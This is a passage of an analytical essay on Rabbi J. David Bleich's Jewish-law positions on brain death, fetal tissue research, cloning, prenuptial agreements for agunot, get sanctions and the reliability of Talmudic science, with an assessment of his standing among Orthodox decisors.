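Both sides therefore add a condition to the breathing test. Bleich admits that nothing in Yoma itself suggests Rashi's condition that the victim be motionless, and Rosner and Tendler's condition is similar. They disagree mainly over whether a heartbeat is the kind of movement Rashi meant. Bleich argues that Rashi's word for "limb" covers any organ. His better argument is that the Talmud could rely on breath because someone who had stopped breathing would soon have no heartbeat either, which is no longer true of someone on a ventilator. His opponents can still say that the Talmud's test is breath, and that Maimonides did not mention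 the heart when he codified the law.

They also disagree about Feinstein. The Chief Rabbinate reported that he had come to accept neurological criteria late in life. In a 1976 responsum he asked for tests of blood flow to the brain, but Bleich reads this as an extra precaution for accident victims, who might start breathing again. In 1978 Feinstein again classed removing a donor's heart as murder, and he published that responsum about eight months before he died. Bleich finds it inconceivable that Feinstein would have published a ruling on life and death that he no longer believed. This is good evidence against a late change of mind, though it has not ended the argument over what Feinstein meant.

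### Heart transplants and the dispute today

In Bleich's view, a surgeon who removes a brain-dead donor's heart kills the donor. He rejects the suggestion that the ventilator keeps the heart beating artificially. The machine supplies oxygen and the heart pumps by itself, which is why it is worth transplanting. Surgeons can now also withdraw life support, wait for the heart to stop and then retrieve organs. But Brody reports that nearly all Orthodox authorities forbid this because withdrawing the ventilator hastens death. Someone who accepts both rulings has almost no way to donate a heart.

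Receiving an organ raises a separate question. In 2010 the Rabbinical Council of America's committee on Jewish law circulated a study that questioned the council's earlier acceptance of brain death. The study concluded that Jews may use an organ even if the surgeon had no right to remove it. A critic writing for JTA objected that it treated donors as murder victims while letting Jews benefit from the killing. The permission is defensible, since using an organ does not undo or repeat its removal. A patient who joins a waiting list is harder to defend, because he relies on surgeons to do what he considers murder.

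After weeks of criticism, the Rabbinical Council of America announced in January 2011 that it had no official position on whether brain-stem death counts as death. It named Bleich among the authorities who say it does not and Tendler among those who say it does, and left each rabbi to decide. That month the London rabbinical court sided with the opponents and ruled out heart and lung donation after brain-stem death, The Forward reported.

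Positions had hardened by 2026. Brody finds that religious Zionist rabbis in Israel unanimously accept the Chief Rabbinate's standard, and prominent Sephardic authorities have also supported it. Ashkenazic haredi (strictly Orthodox) authorities reject it, and North American rabbis remain divided. During Israel's recent war, organs from thirteen soldiers whom doctors had declared dead by these criteria saved 58 people. Israeli law has recognized "respiratory-brain death" since 2008 but accommodates families who reject it.

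In February 2025, doctors at Emory University Hospital in Georgia declared a pregnant nurse brain-dead. They kept her body functioning and delivered her son in June. Loike and colleagues explain that if she was dead, the duty to bury her promptly had to give way to saving the fetus. If Bleich is right, she was a living patient, so the duty did not apply. In 1989 he had mentioned a similar birth 63 days after the diagnosis, and remarked that a "cadaver producing offspring" should make people sceptical of the brain-death definition, though he did not think it settled the matter. The Georgia case strengthens that intuition, but it also counts against his claim at the time that the heart virtually always stops within ten days.

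### Public service

Bleich took these views into government. Bleich (2021), in *Religious Traditions and Public Policy*, argues that religion must begin with truth if it is to inform policy. He means recognizing the truth, not always telling it, since a person may have a duty to lie, for example to a maniac who asks which button fires a nuclear weapon.

In 1984 Governor Mario Cuomo appointed Bleich to New York's commission on life and the law. Bleich was the only member to dissent from its July 1986 report on the determination of death. In 1987 the state adopted a regulation recognizing brain death. The regulation provides for religious objections but lets each hospital decide how far to accommodate them.

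In 1988 Bleich joined a 21-member panel that advised the National Institutes of Health on transplanting tissue from aborted fetuses. Researchers hoped to use the tissue to treat Parkinson's disease and diabetes, but the government had suspended funding while it sought advice. Fletcher reports in *Abortion Politics, Science, and Research Ethics* that the panel voted 18 to 3 to call such research "acceptable public policy" if it followed certain safeguards. One safeguard was that clinics could not raise donation until a woman had decided to have an abortion.

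Two other members, James Bopp and James Burtchaell, argued that researchers who used the tissue would become complicit in the abortions. Bleich wrote his own dissent, which Childress summarizes in *Deliberations of the Human Fetal Tissue Transplantation Research Panel*. He was more concerned with consequences. He expected the safeguards to limit the number of additional abortions without preventing them all, and called this "damage containment". He argued that the duty to save life was weaker than usual because the research's benefits were uncertain, distant and not tied to any identified patient, while the harm was certain and immediate.

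Bleich's comparison is uneven, because nobody could identify either the additional fetuses or the future patients, and the panel had found no evidence that tissue donation had led to more abortions. Childress, who sat on the panel, also notes that Bleich's reasoning might permit the transplants once they were a proven treatment.

The institutes' advisory committee unanimously endorsed the majority's report. But in November 1989 Louis Sullivan, the health secretary, extended the funding ban indefinitely, arguing that the research would increase abortions. President Clinton lifted the ban in 1993.

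In April 2000, Bleich also testified before Congress in support of the Pain Relief Promotion Act. The bill would have protected doctors who prescribed controlled drugs for pain, even if the drugs hastened death, but barred the use of those drugs in assisted suicide. The House had already passed it, but the Senate never voted on it.

### Cloning and the golem

Bleich wrote his column on cloning after the birth of Dolly the sheep, the one success in 277 attempts. Catholic teaching condemns human cloning because it separates reproduction from sexual union. Bleich finds no general Jewish rule against interfering with nature. He argues that God made wheat and left people to bake the bread, and that the Torah's bans on practices such as crossbreeding animals are specific exceptions. The Talmud tells, without disapproval, of two rabbis who used mystical knowledge to create a calf every Friday for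 their Sabbath meal.

In a story from the same passage, Rava made an artificial man, or golem, and sent it to Rabbi Zeira, who spoke to it, got no answer and returned it to dust. Hakham Tsevi, whose ancestor Elijah of Chelm supposedly made a golem, asked whether one could count toward the ten people needed for public prayer. He first suggested that it could, because the handiwork of the righteous is like their offspring. But he concluded that it could not, because otherwise Zeira would have destroyed something useful.

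Later writers disputed this. Zadok of Lublin considered golems human. He thought Zeira might have acted because golems keep growing and become dangerous, which would not show that they aren't human. Hakham Tsevi's son Jacob Emden classed a golem as an animal in human form. Others thought a golem's humanity depended on whether it could speak.

Bleich uses the debate to ask what makes anyone human in Jewish law. He answers with a remark attributed to Chaim Soloveitchik that a horse is a horse because its mother was a horse. Descent determines whether a creature is human, whatever it looks like or can do. In his view, even authorities who deny that a golem, made from dust, is human should accept that a clone is, because it grows from human tissue. Bleich extends this to a clone that develops entirely in a laboratory, though he leaves some doubt about how the law would punish its killer. He also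 accepts that if a woman gave birth to a clone of a chimpanzee, it would be human in Jewish law, while a human clone born to an ape would have a doubtful status.

He and Jacobson returned to the subject in *Cloning* (2015), a chapter of their *Jewish Law and Contemporary Issues*.

Bleich also urges caution about cloning because a clone would be human. The Talmud advises against marrying into a family with three cases of epilepsy or leprosy, and Bleich infers that its sages would have opposed a procedure likely to produce children with defects. He argues that infertility does not justify the risk, because cloning, like adoption, gives a couple a child without curing their infertility.

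Bleich makes an exception for a child with leukemia who needs a bone-marrow transplant and has no compatible donor. The parents could clone the child, since the baby's marrow would match. The sick child is a patient "before us", and saving a life suspends the ban on wounding. Yet Bleich had just endorsed the theologian Paul Ramsey's argument that parents should not choose a child's hazards while choosing to give him life. The cloned baby would face those hazards for someone else's benefit, and Bleich does not explain why a sibling's illness gives the parents the right to impose them.

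## How much authority does Bleich have among Orthodox decisors?

Bleich explains Jewish law in print and has spoken for it in public, but to be a decisor he would also need people to follow his rulings. Nobody appoints decisors, so the evidence of his authority has to come from how other rabbis use his work.

### Disclaimers and readers

In earlier prefaces to *Contemporary Halakhic Problems*, Bleich told readers not to treat the books as a practical guide. In the eighth volume he writes, more mildly, that he does not intend a "definitive compendium" and wants to explain the sources and show why scholars disagree. But he also reaches firm conclusions there, for example about self-driving cars, and a reader with no other English discussion of the question could easily take them as rulings.

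Rabbis do cite Bleich on practical matters. The Rabbinical Council of America named him as an authority on brain death, and rabbis who write about divorce use his arguments. But a rabbi can cite a scholar without following him. Sochaczewski considers Bleich's own positions an important resource, yet he separates Bleich from the decisors, perhaps without meaning to, when he describes the pandemic. "Senior poskim" answered the urgent questions as they arose, and Bleich then collected, analysed and appraised what they had published.

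His seats on government panels are weaker evidence, since neither appointment depended on whether rabbis followed him.

### Who praises him

Some of the praise comes from institutions with an interest in his reputation. Yorkville Synagogue, where he is the rabbi, describes him as "one of today's most respected halakhists", and Yeshiva University, his employer, calls him an authority on Jewish law in its *Faculty Directory*.

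People with less reason to flatter Bleich have also praised him. David Novak reviewed the first volume in 1978 and ranked him among the foremost Jewish thinkers writing on halakhah in English. Sochaczewski, who quotes that review, calls the series a staple of an advanced English-language Jewish library but disputes several of Bleich's claims. In *Prenups Meant to Solve the Problem of the Agunah* (2017), Susan Weiss calls him "a leading U.S. Jewish law authority". Her description is stronger evidence than his university's because she runs the Center for Women's Justice in Israel and has criticized Orthodox rabbis' remedies for the agunah since the 1990s.

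The editors of the Library of Contemporary Jewish Philosophers, the series that includes the 2015 Brill volume, chose Bleich as a thinker, which is no evidence that rabbis follow his rulings. His column in *Tradition* is better evidence, since the Rabbinical Council of America publishes the journal and its editors have trusted him to write about Jewish law for decades. But the column surveys other people's rulings, so it is only limited evidence of his own authority.

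### Haredi or Modern Orthodox?

Wikipedia describes Bleich as an "American Haredi rabbi". The label seems odd for a man who has spent his career at Yeshiva University, the leading Modern Orthodox institution, though it fits his schooling and his position on brain death. Sochaczewski calls him simply an "Orthodox cleric", borrowing Novak's phrase.

Laura R. Frank's *Dependent on the Gentiles*, a history of New York's agunah debate, counts Bleich among the "Centrist" rabbis, her term for the Modern Orthodox leadership. He fits that group on the agunah issue, because Centrist rabbis came to favour prenuptial agreements and he drafted two, while Agudath Israel, the main haredi organization, never embraced the idea. But neither label, Centrist or haredi, is a guide to his position on a given question.

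### Divorce and the agunah

Divorce is a good test of his standing, because rabbinical courts have to choose between scholars' views and sometimes publish their reasons.

A husband must give a get of his own free will. If someone forces him illegitimately, the divorce is void and his wife is still married. Any child she then has with another man is a *mamzer*, whom Jewish law bars from marrying most other Jews. Rabbis therefore fear that a remedy meant to free a woman could harm her if it puts too much pressure on her husband.

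In *A Suggested Antenuptial Agreement*, Bleich traces the modern problem to emancipation. Medieval Jewish communities ran their own courts, and nobody could remarry without their consent. Once the state took over divorce, a husband could end his marriage in a civil court and ignore the rabbis.

Bleich also explains why women suffer more than men. In the eleventh century Rabbenu Gershom banned polygamy and required a wife's consent to a divorce. Biblical law lets a man have more than one wife, so if his wife abandons him and refuses a get, a hundred scholars from three countries can exempt him from the ban. But biblical law forbids a woman to have two husbands, so rabbis cannot give her a similar exemption.

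In 1981 Bleich proposed a prenuptial contract in which the husband promised his wife a fixed amount of support until he gave her a get (a Jewish bill of divorce), even if they lived apart and she had her own income. Jewish law normally excuses him from paying in those circumstances, but he may promise more than the law requires. Bleich argued that the duty to pay did not coerce him into divorcing, because every husband owes support until he divorces, and if that counted as coercion, no divorce would ever be valid.

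Like the *hetter iska*, the contract changes the parties' obligations without changing the law. Bleich admitted that it might make divorce easier and more frequent. He considered this "probably worth the price", given the suffering of agunot and the growing number of mamzerim.

### From a lawsuit to an arbitration agreement

A lawsuit then gave Bleich another way to use the civil courts. Susan and Boaz Avitzur's 1966 Conservative marriage contract required them to appear before the movement's rabbinical court if either spouse asked. After their civil divorce in 1978, Boaz refused to go. In 1983 New York's highest court ruled 4–3 that a judge could enforce the promise like any other agreement to arbitrate.

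Bleich objected to the Conservative clause partly because he held that Conservative rabbis could not serve as judges under Jewish law. He also objected that the clause let their court fine a spouse who disobeyed. Jewish law generally doesn't enforce a penalty that someone accepts assuming he will never have to pay it, so in Bleich's view collecting the fine would be extortion, and a get that a husband gave to escape it might be void. But he thought the ruling showed how to write an agreement without these faults. In 1984 he proposed that couples submit all their divorce disputes, including the get, to a rabbinical court of their choice.

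Frank gives a different account, in which Bleich doubted, even after the Avitzur ruling, that civil courts would enforce a prenuptial agreement, and conceded the point "begrudgingly". But in the sentence she quotes, Bleich wrote "this agreement", meaning the Conservative clause, and Frank changed it to "[an ante-nuptial] agreement". Bleich had published his own support contract two years before the ruling. Frank's broader complaint, that Orthodox rabbis acted slowly and left the work to civil judges, doesn't depend on this quotation.

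### What the rabbinical courts adopted

Mordechai Willig, another rosh yeshiva at RIETS, wrote the agreement that most American Orthodox couples now encounter. In June 1993 the Rabbinical Council of America urged its members to use it or another approved text before every wedding. The husband promises daily support, now $150, as long as the couple lives apart, and both spouses agree to bring any dispute over the get to the Beth Din of America, a rabbinical court in New York.

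The prenuptial agreement contains both of Bleich's ideas, the arbitration clause and the support clause, but Reiss (2024) credits him with neither in *The Halakhic Prenuptial Agreement*. Reiss traces the arbitration clause to a responsum by Feinstein and the support clause to a marriage document used by the medieval communities of Speyer, Worms and Mainz. His list of rabbis who endorsed the agreement includes Ovadiah Yosef and Asher Weiss, but not Bleich.

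Reiss cites Bleich once, for an objection to a rival proposal by Bezalel Zolti, the Ashkenazic Chief Rabbi of Jerusalem. Zolti had argued that a woman with only a civil divorce was "divorced but not completely divorced", a Talmudic category of women whose husbands must support them. The objection is that the category covers a woman whose get is of doubtful validity because of her husband's fault, whereas a civil divorce is not a get.

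Willig also changed the main feature of Bleich's 1981 contract, a fixed sum that nobody could reduce. Willig's agreement lets the rabbinical court lower or cancel the payments. Susan Weiss thinks this weakens the wife's protection, but it also makes the agreement easier to defend. Moshe Sternbuch, a haredi authority in Jerusalem, objected that $150 a day exceeded living costs in Israel and was really a penalty. Asher Weiss answered that the sum matched American living costs and that a husband could dispute it before the court, though the second answer would not apply to Bleich's contract.

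In Israel, the law professor Ariel Rosen-Zvi borrowed the fixed payment in 1986 for a contract that he wanted civil courts to enforce. He expected the rabbinical courts to strike the payment down if a case reached them. By 1999 Israel's rabbinic establishment had not endorsed his contract or any other. Bleich has therefore influenced these agreements as a draftsman. Others used his devices, but the rabbis who approved the American agreement relied on Feinstein and older texts.

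### The get laws and annulment

New York passed its first get law in 1983, after Agudath Israel had gathered a group of lawyers to draft it. Feinstein approved the bill. Anyone who sues for divorce must swear that they have done everything in their power to remove barriers to the other spouse's remarriage. The law does little for a wife who sues a reluctant husband, because only the person suing has to swear.

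Bleich defended the law against the charge of coercion, and *Gray Matter I*, a rabbinic work on current questions, relies on his reasoning. He argues that a civil divorce is a privilege, so a court that withholds it is like someone who withholds a gift from a man until he gives his wife a get. That premise is open to question because a judge cannot arbitrarily refuse a divorce to someone who meets the legal conditions.

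In 1992 the legislature went further and let judges consider a withheld get when dividing a couple's property. Several Modern Orthodox organizations supported the law, but Agudath Israel opposed it as financial coercion. Bleich's comparison with a present would not easily apply to this law, because a husband's share of the marital property is closer to something he already owns.

Bleich was sceptical of annulment too. When rabbis set up a court solely to free agunot by declaring their marriages void from the beginning, he wrote in *Kiddushei Ta'ut* that the news had caused "much puzzlement" among rabbinic scholars. He accepted that Jewish law recognizes annulment, which he described as a finding that the couple were never validly married, but noted that it had seldom been available to help an agunah.

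### The sanctions of Rabbenu Tam

In a two-part study, *The Sanctions of Rabbenu Tam and Their Modern-Day Counterparts*, Bleich (2025) also addresses where to draw the line between withholding a benefit and imposing a penalty. Under these sanctions, members of the community stop speaking to the husband, doing business with him or inviting him home. Joseph Colon, a fifteenth-century Italian authority, gave two reasons why this isn't coercion: the husband can move to a town where nobody knows him, and nobody harms him physically. The first reason is less convincing now that a person's name can spread worldwide within hours.

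Karelitz advised against the sanctions unless a court had grounds for outright coercion. Yosef and Waldenberg nevertheless imposed them as judges on Israel's highest rabbinical court, and most rabbinical courts now take the same approach, including the Beth Din of America. Zylberman (2026) describes the Beth Din's practice in *Rabbenu Tam's Harchakos* and discusses Bleich's study in his notes.

Bleich points to Samuel de Medina, a sixteenth-century authority in Salonika, who thought the sanctions should be used to enforce obedience to the court, not to obtain a get. On this view, people must not tell the husband that they are shunning him to obtain a get, because that would make the sanctions coercive. The Beth Din of America's usual notice would break this rule, because in it the court asks synagogues to announce every month that the man refuses to deliver a get and to limit their dealings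 with him until he takes part in the process. Zylberman cites Avraham Hurwitz, who argues that medieval authorities allowed people to state the reason and that Medina would have agreed if he had seen Colon's full text.

Israeli law also lets rabbinical courts take away a defiant husband's professional licence. Bleich gives several reasons for regarding the licence as property. If he is right, taking it away is a financial penalty, which the sanctions cannot justify.

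Bleich and the court are closer on public shaming. Solomon ibn Adret, a medieval Spanish authority, allowed a court to threaten a husband as long as it did not excommunicate, humiliate or physically hurt him. Isaac ben Sheshet later quoted the passage without the word about humiliation, and some scholars infer from this that shaming is permitted. Bleich thinks the omission proves nothing about a husband who is not under sanctions. But he permits shaming once a court has ordered a get and imposed the sanctions, or even when a husband has ignored its summons.

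Zylberman thus treats Bleich's objections as deserving an answer, but not as settling what the court may do.

### Could the Talmud's sages be wrong about science?

Moshe Meiselman, who dismissed an early proposal for prenuptial agreements in the 1970s, later wrote *Torah, Chazal and Science*, which insists that the sages of the Talmud ("Chazal") could not err about science. Bleich responded in a 2026 video interview. According to an AI-generated summary of the interview in *Rav Bleich on Torah and Science* (Student, 2026), Bleich agrees with Meiselman on most points but finds this one too extreme.

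His evidence comes from the tradition itself. The Talmud acknowledges that non-Jewish astronomers were right in a dispute with the sages. Later authorities recognized that some of its remedies did not work, and Maimonides' code includes medical advice, such as bloodletting, that doctors no longer generally accept. Bleich also accepts as authentic the writings attributed to Maimonides' son Abraham, which separate the sages' authority in Torah from their knowledge of science. Meiselman's side needs to answer all these texts, and disputing the authorship of Abraham's writings would still leave the others.

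This is compatible with Bleich's doctrine of scholarly infallibility, which concerns the interpretation of law. But he warns against assuming that the sages were wrong whenever they seem to contradict modern science. Nature may have changed since their time, they may have been describing different circumstances, or the law may define things differently from science.

Lice are the hardest of his examples. The Talmud permits killing them on the Sabbath on the premise that they reproduce without mating, which is false. Bleich suggests that the law may classify reproduction by what is visible to the naked eye. That would save the ruling without defending the biology, though it is hard to see what discovery could overturn a rule protected in this way. He also questions whether a genetic test can establish paternity when it conflicts with the traditional rules of evidence. Meiselman and Bleich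 both treat the sages' rulings as binding, but Bleich can do so while admitting that some of their science was wrong.
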